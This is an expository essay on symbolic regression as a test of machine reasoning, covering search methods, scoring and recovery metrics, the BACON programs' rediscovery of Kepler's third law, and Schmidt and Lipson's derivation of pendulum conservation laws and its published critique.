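# Equation discovery from data as a test of machine reasoning: symbolic regression benchmarks and their limits

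## What it means to find an equation from data

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of data. The data come as a table in which some columns hold input quantities, such as a distance or an electric charge, and one column holds the quantity to explain. The search must find both the form of the equation and the numbers in it. People did this by hand long before computers. Planck's radiation law, for example, began as a formula fitted to measurements, as Cranmer points out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023). Programs have done it since the late 1970s, and people have treated their rediscoveries of physical laws ever since as evidence that a machine can reason like a scientist. The strength of that evidence depends on how the search works and on what counts as a success.

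In ordinary regression the analyst chooses the form and the computer finds only the numbers. Makke and Chawla (2023), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, illustrate the difference with the force F between two charges q₁ and q₂ at a distance r. An analyst who assumes a weighted sum will write

F = θ₀ + θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂ + θ₃r

and the computer will return the best four values of θ, however wrong the form is. No choice of θ turns this sum into Coulomb's law, F = kq₁q₂/r², because the law multiplies and divides where the model can only add. A neural network might predict the force very well, but nobody could read the law off its weights. Symbolic regression makes the form itself part of the search, at a price that Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, spells out: there is no gradual path from a plus sign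 to a times sign, so the gradient methods that tune numbers so well are no help in choosing operators.

### Trees, skeletons and constants

Most programs store a formula as an expression tree, with operators at the branchings and variables or constants at the tips. Coulomb's law looks like this:

```
          ÷
        /   \
       ×     ×
      / \   / \
     k   × r   r
        / \
      q₁   q₂
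```

A program evaluates the tree from the tips upwards. This tree has nine nodes, four operators and five tips. If the program also has a squaring operator, r × r shrinks to a single branch and the count drops to eight. A person chooses the method's search vocabulary, which is the set of operators and building blocks from which it may compose formulas. A user who leaves out division rules out Coulomb's law in this form, and one who supplies a ready-made "inverse square" operator has already given the method much of the law's form. Desmond therefore seems a little generous in crediting symbolic regression with removing confirmation bias on the grounds that the user no longer imposes a form.

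Replace k in the tree with an open constant c, and what remains is a skeleton: the form of the formula without its numbers. Fitting the skeleton means choosing c so that the squared errors over all rows of the table add up to as little as possible. Here that takes one step. Write gᵢ for the value of q₁q₂/r² in row i, and the best constant is

c = Σ Fᵢgᵢ / Σ gᵢ²

Constants inside a function are harder to fit than constants that only multiply a term. In a skeleton such as cos(c₁x₁) − c₂exp(x₂), the program can't solve for c₁ directly, so it starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step to reduce the error, often with a standard routine named BFGS. The routine can stop at a local minimum instead of the lowest error. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) therefore repeats each fit from up to 30 random starting points, stopping early once five runs come close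 to the best result. A program that does too little fitting may discard the right skeleton because it tested it with the wrong constants. Early genetic programs drew their constants at random, which *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) links to slow convergence and poor values.

### The size of the search

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, give a formula for the number of possible trees. With n operators that each take two inputs, p kinds of operator and L possible tips, the number is

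Eₙ = Cₙ × pⁿ × Lⁿ⁺¹

where Cₙ, the n-th Catalan number, counts the shapes a tree with n branchings can have. Take five operators drawn from the four arithmetical kinds, and three possible tips, say x, y and 1. There are 42 shapes, four choices at each of five branchings and three choices at each of six tips, so the total is 42 × 4⁵ × 3⁶ = 31,352,832. A sixth operator raises it to about 1.2 billion.

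Many of these trees are duplicates. For example, x + y and y + x are different trees for one function, as are the factorised and expanded versions of a polynomial. Two skeletons that differ only in how they write a free constant will also fit any table equally well. Bartlett and colleagues generated every valid tree of up to ten nodes for functions of one variable, using a small vocabulary of arithmetic and powers. They found 5.2 million trees, which represent 134,234 distinct functions. For short formulas, then, a program can try every candidate. Desmond estimates that a full run takes about 200 hours of processor time, and that even far greater computing power would raise the limit by barely one node.

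That steep growth made many researchers suspect that the problem is NP-hard, and Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved it in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has a fast method for any NP-hard problem, where "fast" means that the running time grows only as a power of the input size. Their proof starts from the unbounded subset sum problem, which was already known to be NP-hard. The task is to decide whether numbers from a given list of whole numbers, with repeats allowed, can add up exactly to a target. For example, 6, 10 and 15 can make 31 but not 29. The same puzzle can be written as a table with one row, with 6, 10 and 15 in the input columns and 31 in the output column. If formulas may use only addition, one fits the table perfectly if and only if the puzzle has a solution, which here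 is x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Any fast method that always found the best formula would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. The proof still works if formulas may include arbitrary constants, because a second row of zeros forces the added constant to be zero. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) criticises this construction as limited and reaches the same conclusion from a different problem, about trees in networks.

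Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no method can quickly find the best-fitting formula for every table and every vocabulary. This is a worst-case result, and the hard tables in the proof look nothing like measurements of a pendulum. It also considers only error on the given rows, with no penalty for length, so it doesn't show whether a program will find the target equation, the formula that generated the data. Physical laws are often short, and a straight line or a power law takes only five nodes by Desmond's count. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) stretch the theorem in *LLM-SRBench* when they cite NP-hardness as a reason why genetic search takes a prohibitive amount of computation. The theorem applies equally to language models, and it can't be used to predict how long either approach will take on a textbook law.

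### Four families of method

Genetic programming keeps a population of trees, scores them against the data and breeds from the better ones. Mutation changes a node or a branch, and crossover swaps branches between two trees. Cranmer's open-source program PySR, the usual example today, evolves dozens of such populations side by side and alternates rounds of breeding with algebraic simplification and BFGS fitting. (It simplifies only now and then, because x × x − x × x may equal zero and still be one mutation away from x × x − x × y.)

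Sparse regression starts from a fixed list of terms, such as 1, x, x² and sin x. It models the output as a weighted sum of these terms and penalises the weights so that most drop to zero. The best-known version is SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. The method is quick, but it can return only terms on the list, so it cannot return sin 3x if the list includes only sin x.

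Other researchers first train a neural network on huge numbers of synthetic formulas, each paired with points computed from it. Given a new table of data, the network writes a formula symbol by symbol, either with its constants or as a skeleton whose constants BFGS then fits. Aldeia reviewed the evidence and found that such networks can handle only a few input variables and tend to produce the kinds of formula that filled their training set.

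The newest family of methods uses a general language model to propose formulas. Given the variable names and a description of the problem, the model writes candidate skeletons. A conventional routine fits the constants and reports the error, and the model then revises the skeletons. Shojaee and colleagues allowed each method 1,000 model calls per problem. The fitting routine does most of the numerical calculation, and the skeletons may come as much from recalled formulas as from the data.

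### Scoring a formula

Write yᵢ for the true value in row i, ŷᵢ for the formula's prediction and ȳ for the mean of the true values. The usual measures of numeric fit are the coefficient of determination R², the normalised mean squared error (NMSE) and accuracy within a tolerance τ:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

NMSE = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Acc(τ) = 1 if |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / |yᵢ| ≤ τ in every row, and 0 otherwise

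NMSE and R² carry the same information when computed on the same rows, since NMSE = 1 − R². A formula that always predicts the mean gets an R² of 0, and a perfect one gets 1. Accuracy within a tolerance is stricter in one respect, because a single bad row fails the whole formula. It is also sensitive to tiny errors where the true value is near zero, because they become large percentages.

Fit alone is cheap. Desmond recalls the standard example: a polynomial of degree N − 1 can pass exactly through any N points, and it will usually go badly wrong between and beyond them. Programs therefore keep track of complexity as well, most simply as the number of nodes, and many report a Pareto front, the list of the most accurate formulas at each level of complexity. The front does not say how much accuracy an extra node ought to buy. Desmond's preferred answer is description length, which measures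 both in units of information:

L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the length of the description of the formula H, and L(D|H) is the length needed to encode the errors it leaves in the data D, which equals minus the logarithm of the maximum likelihood. A tree of k nodes drawn from n different symbols contributes k log n to L(H). With four symbols, two more nodes add about 2.8 units, so they are worth including only if they reduce L(D|H) by more than that. The number of nodes also depends on which operators the program has, since tan x takes two nodes with a tangent operator but otherwise has to be written as sin x / cos x, which takes five.

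Symbolic recovery is a different sort of score. It asks for a formula f̂ mathematically equivalent to the target f, usually with some allowance for constants, and the allowance varies. SRBench, the field's shared comparison of methods, accepts a formula if

f̂ − f = a or f̂ / f = b, for some constants a and b

as *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) describes the rule. Under it 3x² passes for x², but sin 3x does not pass for sin 2x. Shojaee and colleagues strip out all parameters and constants before comparing, and then sin 3x does pass. If a scorer goes on to treat exponents as constants, an inverse-square law and an inverse-cube law become the same answer. Recovery rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare for this reason alone.

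Judging a discovered equation also requires deciding whether two formulas are equivalent. A computer algebra system can subtract one from the other, or divide them, and simplify the result, but it may fail to simplify it even when the answer is correct. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) measures this problem on 116 physics formulas. The method solved 74.1% of them by SRBench's symbolic test, but got no credit on 20 problems where its expression matched the test rows to one part in a billion. In 16 of those, the algebra system did not reduce a square root to the form of the target. Counting agreement on the test rows instead gives 90.8%. But numerical agreement can credit a wrong formula, since a wrong formula can also match closely over a limited range.

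The alternative to checking formulas with computer algebra is a model judge, a language model that reads both formulas and decides whether they match. It can handle square roots, odd notation and formulas written as computer code, but it makes mistakes that no algebra system would. Shojaee and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts against their own on 130 problems and found 94.6% agreement, or about seven disagreements. Stricter procedures have produced higher agreement. *LLM-ACES* (2026) has the judge rewrite both formulas in a standard form, make the coefficients generic while keeping the exponents, and match the terms one by one; manual review agreed with 98.4% of the verdicts. *SR-Scientist* (2025) puts each case to the judge ten times and sends split votes to people; agreement on unanimous votes was 98.3%. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*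 (2026) checks answers with algebra first, then takes a majority vote of three model judges on whatever the algebra rejects. This recovers correct answers that the algebra missed, but may also let in a few wrong ones.

*From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) reports gains in symbolic accuracy of between 0.52 and 2.84 percentage points. It uses the ten-vote procedure with human arbitration, which is necessary for differences this small. A single-vote judge with GPT-4o's error rate of a few per cent on those 130 problems would make them hard to distinguish from noise.

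### Why a good fit is not a recovery

Suppose the target equation is y = sin x, the table covers inputs between 0 and 0.5, and a program returns

ŷ = x − x³/6

which is the start of the Taylor series for the sine, its approximation by powers of x. At x = 0.5 the formula gives 0.47917 and the true value is 0.47943, an error of about 0.05%, and everywhere else in the range the error is smaller. For evenly spread points R² comes to roughly 0.9999997. The formula would pass a tolerance test set at a tenth of one per cent. At x = 3, however, it gives −1.5, where sin 3 is 0.14.

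The table gives no sign of this. A complexity penalty would favour sin x, which has two nodes to the cubic's nine, but only if the search vocabulary includes sine. Without it, the cubic may be the best formula available. Measurement noise of even one part in a thousand would hide the discrepancy at any single point.

Makke and Chawla gave sparse regression 20 points from the target sin(x²)cos(x) − 1, with x between −1 and 1, and a list of candidate terms made up of powers of x up to the ninth. The resulting equation scored an R² of 0.999 on new points from the same range, but it was an approximate Taylor expansion of the target. When they added sine, cosine and other functions to the list, R² fell to −3.97, far below what predicting the mean would have scored. The method still could not produce the target, because the target contains a product of functions.

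An out-of-range test, which checks a formula on inputs outside the range it was fitted on, catches many formulas that fit the data but are wrong. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of a cooling object's temperature. It matched those minutes well but then predicted temperatures below room temperature, while a formula from PySR continued to give sensible predictions. The test can still miss errors. Kahlmeyer and colleagues note that at large x, slightly noisy data cannot distinguish x² from x² + log x, although the logarithm may be the scientifically interesting part. For that reason, they prefer to score recovery, meaning whether a method finds the true formula. In the comparisons in *EditSR* (2026), some methods lost symbolic recovery faster than numeric accuracy as the noise grew.

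Recovering the true formula is a better test than close fit of whether a program has found the law, but it is still a poor test of how the program found it. Desmond gave six programs 100,000 noise-free points from the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. Most returned formulas that fitted approximately and showed no sign of the true structure. One, the genetic program Operon, found the curve but with superfluous constants. Only the exhaustive search found it in its simplest form, with constants of 0.6065 and 0.3989, recognisable as 1/√e and 1/√(2π). It did so by trying every formula up to a certain size.

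The method had the highest recovery rate in the test, but few would say it reasons like a scientist. A method could also reach the same score because its allowed functions and operators already contained part of the answer, because the scoring was lenient, or, if it was a language model, because it had memorized the equation. The claim that a machine inferred a law from data therefore depends on whether the experiment ruled out these other explanations.

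## BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON is a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the late 1970s at Carnegie Mellon University and developed with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and later Jan Zytkow. Simon had long argued that people solve problems by heuristic search, using rules of thumb to decide which step to try next. The group wanted to show that scientists discover laws the same way. If a few general rules could take a program from data to famous laws, scientific discovery would not need a separate theory from other problem solving.

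Many philosophers had thought that philosophy could analyse how scientists justify an idea, but that how they find it was a question for psychology (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Scientific Discovery"). In response, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, distinguished strong methods, which use detailed knowledge of a subject, from weak methods, which use very little and therefore work in almost any subject. A scientist in a new field has only weak methods. A program limited to weak methods would therefore be a fair model of such a scientist, and its successes would count as evidence about how scientists make discoveries in new fields.

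*Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes a forerunner of BACON. In 1974 Gerwin gave people, and then a program, ten noisy pairs of x and y from functions such as y = x² sin x + ln x. The program guessed one component of the function from the pattern in the data, subtracted it, and looked for a pattern in the remainder. Gerwin had made up the functions, each with only one input, whereas BACON's problems came from the history of physics and chemistry.

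### Three rules and six planets

For laws that link two quantities, the program needs only three rules:

- If a quantity has nearly the same value in every row, state as a law that it is constant.
- If one quantity rises as another rises, form their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, form their product.

The program adds each ratio or product to the table as a new column and applies the same rules to it as to the original measurements. It can therefore build ratios of products, products of ratios and so on.

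Kepler's third law relates a planet's mean distance from the Sun, D, to its orbital period, P. D³/P² is the same for every planet, and it equals 1 if D is in astronomical units (the Earth's mean distance from the Sun) and P is in years. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Albrecht Heeffer lists the distances in this table as available to Kepler from Tycho Brahe's observations. The periods are modern values.

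| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.202 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.281 | 1.000 |
| Saturn | 9.539 | 29.457 | 0.324 | 3.089 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so the program forms D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P², which stays within about 0.2% of 1. The first rule now applies, and the program outputs the law.

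Nothing in the rules favours the exponents 3 and 2. If the planets obeyed P⁵ = D⁸ instead, D³/P² would still fall slowly with distance, and two more products would lead to the constant D⁸/P⁵. But the three rules can only multiply and divide, and within that search vocabulary the problem is small. Any law of the form P = cDᵇ is a straight line on logarithmic graph paper, with slope b. Mercury and Saturn alone are enough to find it:

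b = ln(29.457/0.241) / ln(9.539/0.387) ≈ 1.4996

Anyone who already suspects a power law between a planet's orbital period and its average distance from the Sun can get Kepler's exponent of 3/2 with a line of arithmetic. This is partly why the law has become a small test problem for modern programs.

### Gases, blocks and a list of successes

For laws with more than two variables, the BACON.4 version varies one variable at a time. Simon and colleagues give the example of n moles of gas at pressure p, volume V and temperature T. With n at 1 and T at 300, the program finds that pV is 2,496 whatever the pressure. It records this result as one entry in a higher-level table, repeats the experiment at other temperatures and finds that pV/T is always 8.32. Varying n then gives pV/(nT) = 8.32, the ideal gas law. People decide beforehand which variables the program may vary and which values it may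 try.

BACON.4 can also introduce quantities that do not appear in its data. In one experiment, a spring pulls pairs of blocks together, and the program receives only the blocks' names and accelerations. Block A paired with B gives an acceleration ratio of 1.20, and A paired with C gives 0.80. The program stores these numbers as properties of B and C. When B replaces A, the ratio for C is 0.667, which is 0.80 divided by 1.20, so the stored numbers also predict the ratios for pairs not used to define them. The program has in effect introduced mass, measured in units of block A's mass. The programmers had helped by telling it that the two positions were interchangeable.

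The other rediscoveries cover a good deal of school physics. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* adds Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and for constant acceleration. *BACON.5* (1981) reports Snell's law of refraction, Black's law of specific heat and Joule's version of the conservation of energy. Simon and colleagues also describe runs on chemical data that produced the law of definite proportions and the relative weights of atoms. The list shows that the rules are general, but it gives no success rate, because Simon and colleagues don't say how many laws they tried without success. The researchers also knew what form each law took when they chose it.

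### How clean the data were

The first version, BACON.1, worked on three invented planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. The group said openly that they had contrived the numbers to fit the law exactly. Heeffer objects that many other formulas fit the same three points, including this one:

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10

Heeffer considers this quadratic simpler than Kepler's law and concludes that BACON.1 missed it because the group had set up the rules to find Kepler's. The comparison is unfair to BACON, because some quadratic will fit any three such points, and this one gives Mercury a period of about minus nine days. Heeffer is right, though, that three rows of data aren't enough to identify a law. BACON.1 found the correct law because it could build only products and ratios.

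BACON.3 worked with all six planets known to Kepler, using their angular positions at different times instead of their periods. It first found that each planet moves at a steady rate of s degrees per day, and then that D³s² is constant, where D is the planet's distance from the sun. This is equivalent to Kepler's third law because the period P is 360/s. Heeffer found that BACON.3's distances were practically the same as Brahe's and Kepler's, but found no table of such angles in the book where Kepler announced the law.

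Simon and colleagues present BACON.4's planetary table as data that Kepler might have gathered, but the numbers fit his third law too closely to be observations. With P in days, D³/P² comes to 7.500 × 10⁻⁶ for five of the six planets, and those five values agree to within one part in 100,000. The Earth, whose distance is 1 by definition, gives 7.496 × 10⁻⁶. Real planets would not agree so closely even with perfect measurements, because Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which by Newton's more exact version of the law raises its value by about a thousandth. Most likely, somebody calculated one column from the other using Kepler's law with a rounded constant.

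Tidying the data probably made little difference for this law. Kepler's distances of 1618, combined with modern periods, give values of D³/P² between 0.991 and 1.006. A program that treats differences of one per cent as noise would still find the law, and BACON.4 had a simple provision for ignoring small errors. Heeffer's warning that real data would make the task dramatically harder is therefore exaggerated in Kepler's case.

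### Who chose the columns?

A more serious objection is that people chose the variables in BACON's table. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (1992), Chalmers, French and Hofstadter argue that much of artificial intelligence starts from representations that programmers have coded by hand, and so skips high-level perception, the process by which people make sense of complex data in terms of concepts. BACON is one of their main examples. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of looking at them, whereas BACON received two columns, both relevant, from people who knew the answer.

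The difficulty lies in having the right quantities to compare. Picking two from a longer list would have been fairly easy, since ten candidates make only 45 pairs and a program could try them all. But astronomers don't observe a planet's mean distance from the Sun. They observe directions in the sky, and they can turn these into distances from the Sun only with a model that puts the Sun in the middle. That work was complete before BACON started.

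Kepler's history suggests how much else he might have put in the table. Heeffer recounts that in 1595 Kepler matched the spacing of the planets to a nest of five regular solids, and that in 1599 he calculated their distances from musical proportions. Kepler dated the idea for the third law to 8 March 1618, rejected it after a miscalculation, and returned to it on 15 May, after seventeen years of work on Brahe's observations. Heeffer concludes that Kepler began with mathematical proportions and then tested them on the data, the reverse of BACON's procedure. Heeffer may well be right, but also concedes that nobody knows exactly how the idea came to Kepler, so the evidence does not rule out a search through the numbers.

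Snell's law is an even clearer example of help from the programmers. It says that when light passes from one medium to another, the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction keep a fixed ratio. The programmers gave BACON.4 the sines instead of the angles. In a note that Heeffer quotes, they write that "we simply told the system to examine the sines". The numbers also can't have been measured, because three of the sines in the table that Heeffer reproduces are greater than 1, which is impossible for any real angle.

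The historical data would have led somewhere else. For many centuries the main authority on refraction was a set of tables by Ptolemy, and Heeffer found that simple quadratic formulas fit them perfectly. For light passing from air to water the formula is

r = (33x − x²)/4

where r is the angle of refraction in degrees and x is the angle of incidence divided by ten. At 80 degrees it gives exactly Ptolemy's value of 50, while the true angle is about 47.6. Ptolemy, or somebody after him, had apparently smoothed the measurements so that the steps between them shrank by half a degree each time. A program that induced a law from those tables could have fitted every row and still got the physics wrong.

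### The reply from Simon's side

Simon and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 1981. They wrote that BACON did not gather data, design experiments or discover anything new to science. Until a program made a new discovery, they admitted, critics could say that its programmers had implicitly supplied the knowledge it needed. They knew of no formal way to settle the matter and could only inspect BACON for assumptions tailored to particular laws, which they judged it to be reasonably free of.

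BACON used the same few heuristics for planets, gases and chemical compounds, and none of them was specific to planets. Its inputs were not general in the same way, because the programmers drew up a separate table for each experiment. The invention of mass in the block experiment is the best evidence that BACON could extend the representation it was given, but even there the programmers had already chosen to measure accelerations.

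The group's second reply was that choosing quantities is another search problem, which other programs could take on. Simon's *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) compares finding suitable data to catching the rabbit, the first step in a recipe for rabbit stew. According to Simon, scientists use the same general methods to search for problems, instruments and representations as they do to search for laws. The group's book, *Scientific Discovery* (1987), suggests that an extended program might one day invent representations of its own. It also estimates, in a passage Heeffer quotes, that inducing laws from data may take up only 1 to 10 per cent of a scientist's time. The group had no data for this figure, but it shows that they did not regard BACON as a model of all the work a scientist does.

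Langley and Zytkow describe FAHRENHEIT, a successor to BACON that provided some of the promised extensions. It also finds where a law stops holding. After finding a law, it increases a variable until the law fails, then narrows down the point of failure by repeated halving. For a mixture of water and mercury, it found the range of temperatures over which Black's law applies. It still started with a list of variables chosen by people.

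Chalmers and colleagues reject in principle this division between representing the data and finding laws in it. They hold that perception is inseparable from the rest of thought, so no separate "representation module" could supply BACON with ready-made tables. BACON's runs can't settle that question, because none of them included the step of building the representation. They do count against Simon's separate claim that his group's programs started from "essentially the same initial conditions" as the human discoverers. That claim is plainly false for Snell's law. For Kepler's third law, BACON did start from essentially the same distances, but without everything else that Kepler had to set aside before comparing the distances with the periods.

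### Fourteen students and Kepler's numbers

In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 students the distances and periods of the planets and asked them to find a law that summarised the numbers. The students did not know where the data came from, and the variables had no meaningful names. The researchers taped the sessions so that they could study how the students searched as well as what they found. Four of the 14 found that one quantity varies as the 3/2 power of the other, and a fifth came very close. Qin and Simon report that the students' methods resembled BACON's heuristics.

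The missing labels made it hard to recall the law from a physics lesson. They also ruled out reasoning about planets, so the students faced BACON's problem rather than Kepler's. The result on that problem favours Simon, because some students got from the two columns to the law by a search much like the program's, with no sign of a special talent for discovery. But the search isn't trivial, since nine of the 14 found neither the law nor anything very near it.

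The experiment fails as a reply to Chalmers and colleagues because the students also received only the right two columns. If anything, it supports the critics. Kepler was one of the best mathematicians in Europe and had the numbers for years, yet more than a quarter of the students found the law in a laboratory task. Modern students' advantage in algebra may account for some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the table, which showed them which two quantities to compare and implied that a law connected them.

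## Conservation laws from a swinging pendulum

BACON's first rule was to state as a law any quantity that stays nearly constant across every row of data. This works fairly well for a program that only multiplies and divides its columns. Once a program can also use sums, sines and cosines, it can build endless expressions that are constant but describe nothing. *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) proposed a way around this problem and tested it on real moving objects. Schmidt and Lipson, both at Cornell University, reported that their program had found laws of energy and momentum "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

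### Four devices and a camera

The experiments used devices from undergraduate physics teaching. Two ran on an air track, which nearly removes friction. The first was a car between two springs, and the second was two cars joined by three springs. The other devices were a pendulum and a double pendulum, in which a second arm swings from the end of the first and the motion can become chaotic. Cameras followed infrared markers on each device, and software estimated velocities and accelerations from the smoothed positions. The data were much messier than BACON's because the devices lost energy to friction and the double pendulum's record had gaps where one arm hid the markers on the other.

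Schmidt and Lipson searched for formulas using genetic programming. According to the paper's supplement, 32 processor cores shared a population of 2,048 formulas, each with at most 128 operations. The formulas could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine.

| Device | Approximate time | Main laws reported |
|---|---|---|
| One car, two springs | 10 minutes | energy, Lagrangian, Newton's second law |
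| Pendulum | 15 minutes | circle, energy, Lagrangian, Newton's second law |
| Two cars, three springs | 1 to 2 hours | energy, Lagrangian |
| Double pendulum | 1 to 2 days | energy, approximate angular momentum |

The Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy. Physicists can derive a system's motion from it, but unlike the total energy it does not stay constant. For the double pendulum, with angles θ₁ and θ₂ and angular velocities ω₁ and ω₂, the energy law had the form

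k₁ω₁² + k₂ω₂² + k₃ω₁ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − k₄cos θ₁ − k₅cos θ₂

Schmidt and Lipson chose this formula by hand from about ten candidates the program returned, the most accurate at each level of complexity. They looked for a "cliff", where slightly more complexity brought a large jump in accuracy on withheld data. For the double pendulum, the cliff came at 32 nodes, and formulas almost twice as long were barely better. They report that the formula at the cliff was an exact law in every experiment. This is good evidence that the cliff is a useful guide, although they knew which laws to expect.

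The constants k₁ to k₅ depend on the masses and lengths of the arms. To find out how, Schmidt and Lipson simulated 100 double pendulums of different sizes, refitted the constants to each, and ran an ordinary symbolic regression on the results. The regression found each constant as a function of mass and length, including the number 19.6, which is twice the acceleration due to gravity. This took under 30 seconds, while finding the form of the law had taken tens of hours.

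### Quantities that never change

The expression sin²x + cos²x equals 1 for every x, so it is "conserved" in every experiment. Expressions such as 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) vary so little that they look constant in noisy data. A search that rewards constancy finds both kinds of expression long before energy, because they are shorter and fit better.

Schmidt and Lipson (2010), in *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations*, describe the obvious remedies and how each failed. They first rewarded formulas that equal zero at every data point, and the search almost immediately returned x − x. They added an algebra check to reject formulas that are always zero, but the search produced some that the check missed, such as (x − 1) − (x² − 2x + 1)/(x − 1). They then required the formula to differ from zero away from the data, which led to formulas like 1/(1 + x²), tiny over most of the data and larger elsewhere.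 They also tried solving each candidate numerically and measuring its distance from the data, but this was slow and the search usually got stuck. In 20 trials of an hour each, none of these direct methods recovered the equation of a circle. The method they settled on recovered it in all 20 trials, each in under a minute.

### Comparing rates of change

That method checks whether a formula predicts how the measured quantities change together. Take a car of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x and velocity v. The program can estimate from the data how fast each is changing, and so the ratio Δx/Δv, the change in position per unit change in velocity. In this system x changes at the rate v and v changes at the rate −kx/m, so the measured ratio will be close to

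Δx/Δv = −mv/(kx)

The program doesn't need to know the right-hand side, because it measures the left.

Now take any candidate f(x, v). If f stays constant, the effect of a small change in x must cancel the effect of the change in v that comes with it:

(∂f/∂x)Δx + (∂f/∂v)Δv = 0

Here ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes with x while v stays fixed, and ∂f/∂v is the reverse. Rearranging gives the ratio that the candidate predicts:

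Δx/Δv = −(∂f/∂v) / (∂f/∂x)

For the energy, ½mv² + ½kx², the two derivatives are ∂f/∂v = mv and ∂f/∂x = kx, so the predicted ratio is −mv/(kx), which matches the data. For sin²x + cos²x, both derivatives are zero, so the predicted ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The near-constant 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) doesn't contain v, so its predicted ratio is zero at every moment, which doesn't match the data.

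The program averages the mismatch over all N data points:

score = −(1/N) Σ log(1 + |measured ratio − predicted ratio|)

A perfect candidate scores zero, and all others score lower. The ratio becomes enormous where the denominator is close to zero, and the logarithm keeps a few such values from dominating the average.

Different formulas can get the same score. Doubling or squaring the energy, for example, multiplies both derivatives by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so only the preference for short formulas favours the plain version. Schmidt and Lipson also print the predicted ratio without the minus sign. With the ratio as printed, the oscillator's energy fails the test and its Lagrangian, ½mv² − ½kx², passes. According to the supplement, they reversed signs or took absolute values to change the type of law they were searching for. With absolute values, both formulas score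 perfectly.

The supplement appears to contain an example of this confusion. It gives the pendulum law found without cosine in the vocabulary as ω² − 19.5999 sin(θ − 1.57079), and describes this as equivalent, by a trigonometric identity, to the exact energy, ω² − 19.6 cos θ. But sin(θ − π/2) equals −cos θ, so the printed formula is ω² + 19.6 cos θ, which is twice the Lagrangian. This may be a misprint, but the formula would have passed a score that ignores signs.

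### Does the score single out laws?

In *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2012), the mathematician Christopher Hillar and the neuroscientist Friedrich Sommer argued that the published method could not have worked as described. They claimed that its scoring rule for systems with more than two variables gives every formula a perfect score. They also claimed that any repaired version contains the physics it is supposed to discover.

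The double pendulum has four quantities that change together, so the effects of any two need not cancel. The supplement therefore adds a correction. It assumes that some variables depend on each other, and replaces the plain derivative of f with one that includes the effect of a partner variable, using the measured rate of change. If the partners are x and y, and r stands for the measured Δx/Δy, the predicted ratio becomes

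(∂f/∂y + r ∂f/∂x) / (∂f/∂x + (1/r) ∂f/∂y)

The top line is exactly r times the bottom line, so the answer is r for any f, and the "prediction" is just the measurement.

In the oscillator with m = k = 1, for example, the measured Δx/Δv is −4/3 when x = 3 and v = 4. The meaningless candidate x + v gives (1 − 4/3)/(1 − 3/4) = −4/3, a perfect match, while the true energy gives (4 − 4)/(3 − 3), or 0/0. Hillar and Sommer also tested formulas of the form αv² + βxv² + γx² on Schmidt and Lipson's own air-track data. The published score was flat across these formulas. A score that incorporated Hamilton's equations of motion peaked at α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 3, which gives the energy per unit of mass.

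Their algebra is correct and applies to Schmidt and Lipson's own worked example. In the supplement, Schmidt and Lipson pair the double pendulum's two angles, find that the prediction reduces to the measured ratio, and present this as confirmation of the formula, although any other formula would also have passed this test.

But the proof covers only the case where the partners are the same two variables whose ratio is under test. The supplement also allows other pairings. For a sphere, x² + y² + z², it can test x against y while pairing x with z, and the predicted ratio is then

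2y / (2x + 2z Δz/Δx)

A point at (1, 2, 2) moving along the sphere in the direction (2, 1, −2) has a measured Δx/Δy of 2. The sphere's equation predicts −2, which is right apart from the sign, while the wrong candidate x + y predicts 1. This pairing therefore distinguishes the two candidates, and one such pairing is enough because the supplement scores each candidate on its worst pairing. The 2010 chapter also reports that the program found the energy of a simulated four-variable spring pendulum in all 20 runs, which it could not have done with a score that was the same for every candidate. Most likely the program worked and the supplement explained it badly, using an example that happened to be the one case where the score can't tell candidates apart.

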